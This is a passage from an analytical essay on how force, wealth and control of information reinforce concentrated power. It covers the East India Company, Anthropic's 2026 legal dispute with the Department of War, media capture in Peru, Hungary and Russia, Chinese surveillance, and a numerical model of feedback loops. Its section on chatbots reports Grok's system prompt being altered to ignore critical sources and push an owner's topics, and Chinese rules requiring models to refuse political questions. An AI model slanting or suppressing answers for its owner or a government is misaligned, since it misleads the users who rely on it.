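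Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and used the opportunity to pass the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India. In 1784 a second act put the Company's political and military decisions under a government board. Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and closed down its remaining commercial business in 1833. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and a year later Parliament transferred the Company's territories and troops to the Crown.

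Parliament eventually brought the Company under control, but other governments may not be able to do the same with such companies. Parliament succeeded because the Company depended on Britain for its charter, its credit and most of its senior staff, and because its troops were thousands of miles from London. It succeeded even though many of its members owned Company shares. Indian rulers had no comparable hold over the Company, and most of those who fought it lost. Control also took 93 years from the grant of 1765, during which the Company conquered most of India. Power over Bengalis remained concentrated after Company rule ended, because the Crown took over an administration that they still could not vote out.

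### Anthropic and the Department of War

The American government is much stronger than any AI company, so its relations with AI companies are closer to Parliament's with the East India Company than to Awadh's. In 2026, though, Anthropic tried to restrict how the military used its product. It had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) in July 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

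In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but considered today's AI too unreliable for them. He also thought that, without safeguards that do not yet exist, such weapons would lack the judgement of professional troops.

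The department thought a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

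Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for departments that needed time to replace them. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This went beyond choosing another supplier, because it also threatened Anthropic's sales to private companies. The company told the court that such a ban would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Within hours of the break, its rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

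The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The evidence that Anthropic might do so consisted mainly of a four-page memorandum, and the government no longer claimed that the company could access Claude once the military had installed it. Judge Lin also noted that the department kept negotiating after the designation, and that an official wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

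The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had meanwhile refused to suspend the designation under the other law, and on 25 September it upheld that designation two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and that the majority decided manipulation does not require bad intentions. On that reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. The judges also decided that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

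The two courts disagreed on the facts as well as the law. Judge Lin called the usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority in Washington thought Anthropic could enforce its terms through training, which might cause a defence system to fail when the military needed it. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

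The designation therefore still bars Anthropic from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, but the California ruling struck down the broader ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

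Neither side could impose its terms on the other. The department had other suppliers, and Brandi Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that the department expected to move its classified work off Claude within about seven months of the dispute. But Anthropic survived because most of its customers are private and the courts protected its right to sell to them. On 19 November it raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Other parts of the government also wanted its technology. In December, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic began offering its cybersecurity model to vetted public-sector teams through a government cloud service.

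The department did not eliminate supplier restrictions either. OpenAI says its military contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's original safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and outsiders cannot easily check who is right. Employees also have some influence. During the February dispute, more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits (Fortune, 2026).

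Anthropic's two restrictions could check state power, because they cover things that would help a government seize or keep it. But the same ability would let a company impose restrictions that served only itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues in the department's favour that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not control lawful military uses of a system on which operations depend. It would be better for Congress to set the limits, since voters can remove legislators but not a company's chief executive. Until it does, the limits will be set either by an executive branch that wants none beyond existing law or by companies that choose their own.

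### Turning money into labour

Turning money into power is slow today because it mostly means paying other people to work. Willing people are hard to recruit, and a new worker takes about two decades to raise and educate. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects "a much stronger feedback loop between wealth and power" than exists now, because an AI workforce can be expanded by copying AIs.

The East India Company's dependence on human soldiers limited its power. It had to recruit, drill and pay them, and its rule ended after many of them rebelled in 1857, which an army of obedient machines would not have done. Less violent work also depends on people's cooperation. A firm that wanted to investigate every member of a legislature, draft thousands of amendments or challenge every unfavourable regulation in court would today need a large professional staff, some of whom might resign or talk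 to the press.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, AI would raise φ, the amount of power that each unit of spending buys. If φ doubled in the earlier example, the elite would no longer give up when citizens had an advantage of 30. It would spend 52.5, win about 94% of the time and gain 41 on average. A constitution that gave citizens that advantage would therefore no longer be enough to stop the elite.

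There is already some evidence that AI makes cybersecurity labour cheaper. The consultancy Booz Allen says that one analyst using an Anthropic model reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months, though this is the company's own account of a product trial. unwire.hk reports that participants in the trial programme found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, and that Anthropic now expects checking them to become the bottleneck and advises managers to assign more people to it. For now, buying AI labour can therefore increase the need for human labour elsewhere.

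AI would also make it easier to turn state power into wealth, since a government that seized an AI company would get most of its workforce too. Human labour is harder to seize because, as Hadshar points out, nobody can confiscate a person's ability to work, although a government can lock the person up.

Scarce computing power is the main limit on buying AI labour, but it affects some buyers more than others. Suppose there is enough hardware for 10 million AI workers, and existing buyers spend $100 billion a year on them, or $10,000 each. A new buyer arrives with $50 billion, enough for 5 million workers at that price. If the supply cannot grow, the price rises to $15,000 and the new buyer gets only 3.3 million. The existing buyers are left with 6.7 million, a third fewer than before. Expensive hardware therefore slows the build-up of AI labour while giving the richest buyers a larger share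 of it.

Several steps in making AI chips are close to monopolies, so suppliers can charge high prices. Akimitsu explains that when one monopolist sells to the next, each adds its own margin, so output is lower and prices are higher than if a single company owned every step. A firm that controls one step can also refuse to supply a buyer. A few countries have a similar hold over the minerals that chips need, but Akimitsu doubts that this is permanent, because for every mineral with known reserves, deposits are spread among more countries than refineries are. Other countries could build their own refineries, though this would take years.

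Governments can control who gets AI hardware rather than leave it to the richest buyer. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that this hardware is unusually easy to regulate because it can be detected and counted, and sellers can withhold it. A legislature could use such controls to limit how much any single buyer gets, but a president or ruling faction could use them to reserve the hardware for allies, who would then have the money and labour to help keep that president or faction in office.

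## How do control of information and the other two pathways feed each other?

Governments can use public money to pay for favorable news coverage, and rich people can buy news outlets and platforms. This may help both win elections or keep property, because fewer people learn what they are doing. Economists have measured parts of this process in Peru, Hungary, Russia and China. No single study covers every link, and the evidence about AI systems is newer and more limited.

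### Buying television in Peru

Alberto Fujimori was president of Peru from 1990 to 2000, but his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran much of the government. Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992. By the late 1990s Peru again had elections, courts and private media, and Montesinos was bribing people in all of them. He demanded receipts, made people sign contracts and filmed many of the meetings, so that anyone who betrayed him could expect to be incriminated too.

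In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records, along with testimony and press investigations, to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

| Who took the money | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges, a rough guess |
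| The three largest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

Montesinos paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month to let him review each day's news before it aired and to broadcast nothing about election candidates without his written approval. The government also became Peru's biggest advertiser, and Montesinos arranged legal and tax favours for media owners.

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. But a bribe's size depends on the seller's bargaining position as well as on what his silence is worth. Fujimori's party was ten votes short of a majority in Congress, and Montesinos had 69 opposition members to choose from, so if one asked for too much, he could go to another. He couldn't do this with television, because a single popular channel that kept reporting could ruin the arrangement. Suppose complete control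 was worth $10 million a month to him and he was paying the other channels $3 million. The last channel's owner could then ask for up to $7 million.

Judges were also cheap to bribe because Fujimori had already weakened them. By 1997, 73% of Peru's judges held provisional posts, and the government could dismiss them. So the prices partly reflect an earlier power grab and don't show that television mattered a hundred times as much as a judge.

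McMillan and Zoido have a second argument, which doesn't rely on bargaining. They write V(M, J) for the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judges. They propose that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, but V(0, 1) = 0.

Controlling the media is useful to a government even if it doesn't control the judges, but the reverse isn't true. A bribed court can rule for the government, but if everyone hears about the bribe, the public may remove the government anyway. A general at one of Montesinos's meetings said, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

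The money and force behind this control came from the state. The intelligence service's secret budget had grown more than fiftyfold since 1990, and the armed forces and Interior Ministry contributed cash. When Channel 2's owner, Baruch Ivcher, allowed reports in 1997 on torture and Montesinos's income, the government cancelled his citizenship. Foreigners couldn't own television channels, so a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Ivcher said he had earlier refused a bribe of $19 million. The takeover led to protests in Lima and condemnation abroad, which helps explain why Montesinos generally preferred bribery.

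Control of information also helped Montesinos keep power. He boasted that no channel had shown an opposition candidate's press conference, so "It never existed." In fact Channel N, a cable station owned by the newspaper *El Comercio*, had shown it. Channel N had only tens of thousands of subscribers and was the one private news channel he had not bought.

On 14 September 2000, opposition politicians released a video of Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets. The channels Montesinos had bribed soon broadcast it too, although he had warned their owners that they would fall with him. On 16 September Fujimori announced new elections, and in November he resigned by fax from Japan.

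Many Peruvians had suspected corruption for years, and independent newspapers had reported it, but Montesinos could deny what the papers printed. The broadcast showed everyone the same evidence, and everyone knew that everyone else had seen it, so citizens could coordinate much as officers do in a coup.

The tape brought down a government that was already weak. Growth had slowed to 1.2% a year, and Fujimori had just rigged an election. In Ukraine, recordings released the same year implicated President Leonid Kuchma in harassing opponents and manipulating votes, but he survived the protests. Exposure seems to have been necessary in Peru, but it isn't always enough to remove a leader.

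It also mattered that people believed what they saw. In experiments on more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians could regain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. This won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched a video of it. Convincing AI video was not yet common, so a future politician filmed as Kouri was might be more believable calling the video fake than Kouri was claiming the money was a loan.

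### Advertising for good coverage in Hungary

In Hungary the payments were legal and mostly public. The state lottery, the tourism company and other state-owned firms buy a lot of advertising from newspapers and billboard companies. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) examined whether Viktor Orbán's governments used this advertising to reward friendly owners. Until 2015 the most important of these owners was Lajos Simicska, Orbán's former university roommate.

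Szeidl and Szucs compared how state-owned and private firms advertised when an outlet's owner gained or lost political connections. They needed the comparison because a state-owned firm might have good commercial reasons to advertise in a right-wing newspaper. Private firms also wanted to reach customers but had less reason to please the government.

| Event | State-owned firms' advertising in the affected outlets | Private firms' advertising |
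|---|---|---|
| Orbán wins the 2010 election, a year after Simicska's group buys billboard companies | from 30% of their billboard spending to over 80% | stays below 30% |
| Simicska's business partner buys the free newspaper *Metropol*, 2011 | from 20% of their print spending to 50% in a month | hardly changes |
| Simicska and Orbán fall out, February 2015 | from 60% of their print spending to 20% | hardly changes |

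The readers who picked up *Metropol* in underground stations can't have changed much in a month. Billboards have no editorial line, so a wish to support conservative journalism doesn't explain the second shift either. The most convincing remaining explanation is a political favour.

In return, the owners' outlets gave government corruption less coverage. Szeidl and Szucs listed corruption scandals and counted the articles that mentioned them. After Simicska broke with Orbán, the share of such articles in his daily *Magyar Nemzet* rose by about 1.25 percentage points compared with another right-wing paper. Before the break it had covered the scandals slightly less than that paper did, and afterwards it devoted about 70% more of its articles to them. When a business group with ties to the central bank governor's family bought the news site Origo in 2016, state advertising rose and coverage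 of scandals fell by 1.65 percentage points compared with its main rival.

State power also enriched friendly owners here. The average annual profit of *Magyar Nemzet*'s publisher roughly tripled between 2002–09 and 2010–14. Szeidl and Szucs estimate that each dollar given to friendly owners in this way cost the government about $1.90. A separate study of three Hungarian governments, summarised in Statewatch's *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market*, calls state advertising a powerful tool of political favouritism.

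Simicska's fortune did not give him much power over Orbán. When they fell out, he lost the advertising within months. After 2015 the government spread its favours among several owners with no business ties to one another, none of whom could threaten it as a single dominant owner might have. *Magyar Nemzet* closed in April 2018, days after Orbán won another election.

Hungary is good evidence that political power can buy coverage, but only weak evidence that coverage produces political power. Szeidl and Szucs think the missing coverage probably distorted voters' beliefs, but they did not measure this. The timing also counts against the idea that captured media put Orbán in office. In 2006, right-wing owners had only 4% of the print market and no billboards. By 2012, two years after his party's landslide, they had more than a quarter of both markets.

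### NTV and the Russian election of 1999

The effect of news coverage on votes has been measured directly in Russia. In the parliamentary election of December 1999, state television channels backed Unity, a party that supporters of Prime Minister Vladimir Putin had created only months before. NTV, owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, was the only national channel independent of the government, and its coverage was much more critical.

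About three-quarters of Russians could receive NTV. It had taken over transmitters that Soviet planners built for an educational channel, so its coverage did not simply follow support for the opposition. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared election results in areas with and without NTV, adjusting for other measured differences between them.

Unity, the government's party, did 8.9 percentage points worse where people could watch NTV. The main opposition parties together did 6.3 points better, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. Unity won about 23% of the national vote, behind the Communists, who came first with 24%. About three-quarters of people could watch NTV, so if the effect was the same everywhere, taking it off the air would have added about 6.7 points to Unity's share, bringing it to about 30% and probably putting it ahead of the Communists.

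People who already disliked the government might have preferred NTV, so Enikolopov and colleagues also used a survey that had asked people, a month before the election, how they planned to vote. Among people with the same plans, those who watched NTV were more likely to end up voting for the opposition.

The adjustments can't rule out every hidden difference between areas. The circumstances were also unusual, since several parties were new, few voters had lasting loyalties, and the other national channels all favoured the same side. One more critical outlet in a country with hundreds would probably matter much less.

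The state took NTV from its owner, Gusinsky, within 16 months of the election. He had borrowed heavily, and Gazprom, a gas company whose largest shareholder was the state, had guaranteed some of his debts. Police arrested him in June 2000 and held him for three days. In July he signed an agreement to sell his media companies to Gazprom. In an annex, the press minister promised that prosecutors would drop the charges. Gusinsky left the country and said he had signed under pressure. In April 2001 Gazprom's managers took over the NTV studios, and many of the journalists left. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the authorities had used his detention to force the sale.

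The study therefore shows how many votes an independent channel could take from a government, and in the takeover a government used its police and its largest company to remove such a channel. It is natural to infer that NTV's effect on voters led to the takeover, but there were other possible reasons. NTV had also reported critically on the war in Chechnya, and Gusinsky really did owe the money. Nobody can rerun the later elections with NTV still independent, so the effect of losing it may have been larger or smaller than 6.7 points.

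NTV had supported President Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, and the channel's president, Igor Malashenko, worked on the campaign. Its independence from the Kremlin in 1999 reflected its owner's interests that year and depended on his fortune, which the state was able to take away.

### Facial recognition in China

To resist a government, people need to act together as well as have information, and surveillance can stop them from acting together even if everyone knows the truth. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese officials buy facial recognition in response to protests, whether the technology curbs protest, and how the sales affect the companies.

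Researchers used a database of news reports to locate 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched these with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras rose after unrest. Martin Beraja told journalist Lucas Laursen, in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, that there was "a strong relationship with unrest".

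It is harder to show that the technology reduces protest. Officials buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might find more unrest in the places with the most cameras, even if the cameras worked. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather. People are more likely to gather outside on some days than others, and a police department's earlier purchases don't affect whether it rains. The method has three steps:

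1. Estimate how much suitable weather normally increases unrest.
2. Separate the places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition from those that had bought little.
3. Check whether the same weather leads to a smaller increase in the places that had bought a lot.

In a hypothetical example, good weather might raise the chance of unrest from 10% to 16% in a city with little facial recognition, but only from 10% to 12% in a city with a lot. The technology's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, 4 percentage points. Beraja and colleagues found that good weather produced less unrest where officials had bought more facial recognition technology, including when the analysis accounted for differences in local wealth.

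Facial recognition firms produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it. Some of the new software was for commercial customers, and the firms became more likely to export. Firms without contracts did not noticeably suffer. Police contracts can give a company money and access to huge numbers of images, and software trained on those images can be useful elsewhere.

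MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes this as a cycle in which surveillance quells dissent and helps the country innovate. There is better evidence for each half of the cycle than for the whole. Beraja and colleagues did not show that a police force using a particular piece of new software suppressed the next protest better than it had with the old version. More software also doesn't necessarily mean better software or richer owners.

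Using weather in the analysis helps with the problem that officials buy equipment where they expect trouble. But officials who buy facial recognition may also hire more police or censor more posts, and some of the apparent effect of the cameras could come from those measures. A database of news reports also misses unreported protests, and reporting might decline where surveillance is heavy. Nor does an absence of protest show what people believe, since they may be just as angry as before and more afraid that the police will identify them. The study shows a government weakening people's ability to coordinate, but it doesn't show anyone persuading them.

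### Who changes a chatbot's answers?

An owner can change what a chatbot tells millions of people by editing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a user types anything. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case. In February 2025, users discovered that its prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its answers to unrelated questions. Musk had often posted about the subject. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing its prompts.

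In July 2025, when a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, its answer was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues.

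Musk's public promise and the new answer that followed it are documented. Nobody outside xAI knows who ordered the February and May changes, and nobody has measured whether Grok's new answers changed its users' opinions. The persuasion experiments make some effect plausible, but they tested chatbots used to argue for a position, and Grok was mostly answering questions. In the same month, xAI won a military contract with the same upper limit as those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the contract's size doesn't suggest that xAI was rewarded for Musk's support of Trump.

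The evidence is stronger for X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022 and merged with xAI in March 2025. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 American users. Some saw posts in chronological order, and others saw a feed chosen by X's algorithm. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm had moved towards conservative positions on subjects such as the investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. The switch did not detectably change which party they identified with.

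Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. This may be why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone at X intended the result, since an algorithm designed to keep people reading might favour the same posts.

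### Governments and model outputs

China's government has the most direct control over what chatbots say. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and providers have to register their models with the authorities. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies are to test their models with questions the models should refuse to answer, and the models must refuse at least 95% of them. The models may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

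The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate when they did reply. Some of this might come from training on Chinese text that was already censored, but Pan and Xu found a larger gap between Chinese and foreign models than between questions asked in Chinese and in English, which suggests that the companies' own choices matter too.

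McMillan and Zoido's reasoning about television also applies to chatbots. A single independent chatbot could reveal what a government is censoring, just as Channel N exposed Montesinos's bribery, so a government that wants to keep a subject quiet has to control all the popular ones. China does this by licensing every public chatbot service and blocking foreign ones, which costs much less than bribing each owner. This works less well abroad, where people can choose other models.

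The American government has mostly used its purchasing power to influence language models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatened accurate answers. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into their contracts. The order doesn't apply to what companies offer the public, but a company might find it cheaper to train one model for both the government and the public.

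It is uncertain whether companies have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their models in late 2025. They may have been responding to the order, but they also had a commercial reason, since many users in both parties thought chatbots leaned left. The government's role is a problem because it both buys the models and decides what counts as neutral, even though a neutral model would be a good thing and asking for one is not censorship.

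Other officials have objected to particular answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to demand an explanation after chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents for his record on antisemitism. The same month, a court in Ankara ordered a block on Grok posts that insulted President Erdoğan. Both were attempts to influence what chatbots say, but there is no good evidence yet that they changed how any company trains its models.

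### Technology owners and the news

*The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) describes a "tech-oligarchic model" emerging in the United States, alongside a Russian model and an Israeli one in which billionaire patrons link private and political control. The description of the American model is based on media deals. In August 2025 the film company Skydance took over Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS. David Ellison heads Skydance, and his father Larry, the founder of the software company Oracle, helped finance the deal. In February 2026 Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN.

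Oracle also rents computing power to AI companies. Since January 2026, it has owned 15% of the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States and has been responsible for securing the app's recommendation algorithm. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell or leave the country, and Trump postponed the deadline several times while his administration negotiated over who the new owners would be.

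The Paramount deal needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator. Meanwhile, Trump was suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, in a case many lawyers thought weak. Paramount settled for $16 million in early July 2025, Skydance promised to appoint someone to review complaints of bias, and the regulator approved the takeover on 24 July. In October the new owners bought The Free Press, an opinion and news site, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News.

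This looks like the Hungarian exchange of favours, but it is harder to prove. The regulator's chairman denied any connection between the settlement and the approval, and companies often settle weak cases to avoid the cost and delay. Szeidl and Szucs could compare state-owned advertisers with hundreds of private ones before and after several events. Paramount is a single case, and we can't observe what the regulator would have done if the company had refused to pay. The promise about bias is firmer evidence, since Skydance made it to the regulator in writing while its application was pending.

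In a 2019 study, Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain used transcripts from 743 American television stations to measure how local news changed when Sinclair, a conservative company, bought a station. Coverage of national politics rose by about a quarter, mostly at the expense of local politics, and the station's language moved to the right compared with other stations in the same city. Viewer demand didn't drive these changes, and the stations lost a small part of their audience. The study makes it reasonable to expect owners to affect CBS or CNN, but Sinclair had an unusually strong political identity, so its effect may not be typical.

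Owners can also have this effect through outlets they already own. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned the Washington Post since 2013 and for years largely left its opinions alone. In October 2024 he stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris, and more than 200,000 people cancelled their subscriptions. In February 2025 he told its opinion section to support "personal liberties and free markets". Bezos denied that business interests had influenced him. Amazon and his rocket company, Blue Origin, both sell to the federal government, which gives him a motive to please it but doesn't prove that he acted on that motive.

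AI companies have begun to buy media outlets themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show popular in the technology industry, and promised to leave its editorial decisions alone. TBPN's audience is far smaller than CBS's, but it includes many of the investors and engineers who might notice early if OpenAI were doing something wrong.

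## When do the links add up to a self-sustaining loop?

In Peru, Fujimori's government used public money to buy favourable television coverage, which in turn helped protect the government. Despite this feedback loop, Fujimori resigned about two months after one video became public. Links between the routes to power exist almost everywhere there are rich and powerful people. They lead to extreme concentration only if each round of the loop leaves a group with more power than it had before, which depends on both how much its advantages reinforce one another and how fast they fade.

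### A model of three pathways

A small model makes the difference visible. Its numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a group has an advantage over everyone else in force (command of soldiers, police and public offices), in wealth and in information. From one period to the next, each advantage keeps 80% of its size. The rest disappears because soldiers desert, competitors copy products and secrets leak. Each advantage also adds 0.15 of itself to each of the other two, as when money buys a newspaper or an office brings in contracts. If F, W and I are the group's present advantages, then:

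- next period's force = 0.80F + 0.15W + 0.15I
- next period's wealth = 0.15F + 0.80W + 0.15I
- next period's information = 0.15F + 0.15W + 0.80I

A group that starts with 100 units each of force, wealth and epistemic influence will have 110 of each one period later, because it keeps 80 of each and gains 15 more from each of the other two. If only force and wealth are linked, it will have 95 of each of those two, and if nothing is linked, it will have 80 of all three.

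| Links that work | Long-run factor per period | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | halves in about 3 periods |
| Force and wealth, both ways | 0.95 | halves in about 14 periods |
| Force to wealth to information, with no way back | 0.80 | fades, sometimes after a rise |
| The same chain, with information also adding to force | 0.95 | halves in about 14 periods |
| All six | 1.10 | doubles in about 7 periods |
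| All six, but force and wealth harm each other | 0.95 | halves in about 14 periods |

A group may start with only one of these advantages, but over time its advantages settle into fixed proportions. From then on, they all grow or shrink by the same factor each period, which mathematicians call the dominant eigenvalue. The loop sustains itself if this factor is above 1. If it is below 1, the group's advantages die away unless something outside the loop replenishes them.

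The settling takes time, and it can mislead anyone watching only one pathway. Here is a group that starts with wealth alone, with all six links working and the figures rounded:

| Period | Force | Wealth | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 15 | 80 | 15 | 110 |
| 4 | 43 | 61 | 43 | 146 |
| 8 | 70 | 74 | 70 | 214 |
| 12 | 104 | 105 | 104 | 314 |

The group's total advantage grows by 10% every period, but its wealth falls for four periods and doesn't fully recover until the twelfth. A competition regulator who looked only at the group's wealth would conclude that the problem was going away without intervention.

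It is also possible to mistake temporary growth for a self-sustaining loop. Suppose force adds strongly to wealth, at 0.5, but wealth adds nothing to force. If a group starts with 100 in force, its total rises to 130 after one period and 147 after three. By the tenth period the total is down to 78 and still falling, because nothing has replaced the force the group lost.

A strong link in one direction isn't enough if the link in the other direction is very weak. With only two pathways, the loop grows if the product of the two links exceeds 0.04, the square of the 20% that each advantage loses. If force adds 0.5 to wealth, wealth has to add more than 0.08 to force. Ben Ali's Tunisia seems to have fallen short of this threshold. His office enriched his relatives very effectively, but their money did little to keep him in power. Most of the studies of Hungary, Russia and China measure one direction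 well but only infer the other.

In the last row of the first table, force and wealth each take 0.15 away from the other. This is plausible, because a ruler whose police seize businesses will frighten investors, and businessmen he has allowed to grow rich may fund his rivals. Weaker negative links would also stop the growth. If force and wealth had no direct effect on each other, they would still be connected through information, and the factor would be just above 1.01. If each took only 0.03 from the other, the factor would drop below 1.

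### How much depends on the numbers

The model sets the links at 0.15, but several other values are just as defensible. At 0.12 the factor is 1.04, and the group's advantage takes about 18 periods to double instead of 7. At 0.09 the factor is 0.98, and the advantage shrinks. We can't tell 0.12 from 0.09 with existing evidence. Enikolopov and colleagues measured an independent channel's effect in percentage points of the vote, while Szeidl and Szucs measured advertising budgets. There is no way to convert between those units, let alone one that would hold for AI companies.

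Suppose a legislature passes a law that cuts the strength of every link from 0.15 to 0.09. If it acts at once, the group's advantage never rises above its starting level. If it waits ten periods, the advantage will have grown to 2.6 times that level and will take another 47 periods to fall back. If the group's lobbyists then win back a third of the cut, each link rises to 0.11 and the advantage grows again by 2% per period, so the law has only slowed that growth.

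If a modeller simulates a public that becomes alarmed late and a legislature that acts later still, the simulation will produce a year after which reform comes too late. That year depends on the assumed delays and strength of lobbying, and slightly different assumptions might move it by decades or mean it never arrives. Such a simulation is useful for finding which assumptions matter most, but the date itself deserves little weight.

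The three-pathway model is also linear, meaning that doubling an advantage always doubles its effect. It therefore leaves out ceilings. A group cannot own more than all of the wealth or mislead more people than there are, so every growing loop must eventually slow down. The level at which growth stops matters a great deal. A group that levels off with a third of a country's wealth and two of its six television channels is a serious problem, but other people can still contest its power.

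Thresholds are missing too. A bribe too small to tempt a channel's owner buys no coverage, and Montesinos found that controlling nearly all the news was worth much less than controlling all of it. Suppose the links start to work only once a group's total advantage reaches 100. A group with 90 will have 72 a period later and keep declining, while one with 110 will have 121. A link can therefore do nothing for years and then begin to work, so the absence of a runaway process up to now is weaker reassurance than it seems.

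Finally, rivals may have loops of their own. If two groups start with 200 and 100 units and both grow by 10% a period, the first will always have twice as much as the second. If the second grows by 12% instead, it will catch up in about 39 periods. Power concentrates only if one group's loop grows faster than its rivals' loops, or if the rivals drop out.

### When one change undoes another

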